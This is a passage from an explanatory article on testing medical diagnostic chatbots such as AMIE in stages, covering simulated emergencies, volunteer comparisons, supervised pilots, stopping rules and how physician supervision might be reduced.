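| 6. Less supervision | Ordinary users | A later review finds harm that a watching doctor would have prevented |

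The team should repeat the simulated emergencies from the first stage whenever it changes the model or its instructions, even halfway through a study with patients, because each change can bring back an old fault. This needn't be much work. Mittal and colleagues explain that clinicians in SIM-UT needed only the chatbot's WhatsApp number to run the simulations themselves.

The second stage is the best one for testing two chatbots against each other with real people, because mistakes there do no harm. If the winner of the simulated comparison loses with volunteers, the team should trust the volunteers' results and find out what the simulated patients did differently. Only one chatbot needs to go on to patients, and neither should if volunteers do badly with both.

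A pilot with ten patients is a test of the supervision. It is too small to show that a chatbot is safe, because even if no patient is harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 26%. The Boston team paused recruitment after its first ten patients and read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervisors were doing their job. It found no reason to change the protocol and carried on. If a team finds a danger that the supervisors missed, it should fix the supervision before recruiting anyone else, even if the patient came to no harm.

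In the first clinic studies, the chatbot could also keep its diagnoses from patients. In an earlier simulated test, AMIE only took the history, then sent its diagnoses and treatment plan to a supervising physician. If the Boston study had worked this way, a doctor could have decided whether to raise the possibility of cancer with the patient who became anxious. But such a study wouldn't show how patients react to a chatbot's conclusions, which researchers will have to test eventually.

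The four criteria in Boston were rules for stopping a single conversation. A rule for stopping the whole study is easy to write for missed emergencies but harder for small corrections, because each seems harmless by itself. The team could decide, for example, to pause the study if supervisors correct a medical fact in more than one in twenty conversations.

If a randomised trial goes well, the team can reduce supervision gradually. A physician has to rate every reply from Mo, Alan Health's chatbot, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all replies from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if a reply was inappropriate. Both arrangements take less of a doctor's time than watching conversations live, but a patient may act on bad advice before anyone reads it.

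Doctors should review a random sample of the conversations in which the chatbot seems confident, as well as those in which it seems unsure. In the Boston data, AMIE grew more confident as its conversations went on, whether or not it had the right diagnosis, and its confidence did not predict its accuracy. If the random sample contains a mistake that put a patient in danger, the team should go back to full supervision.
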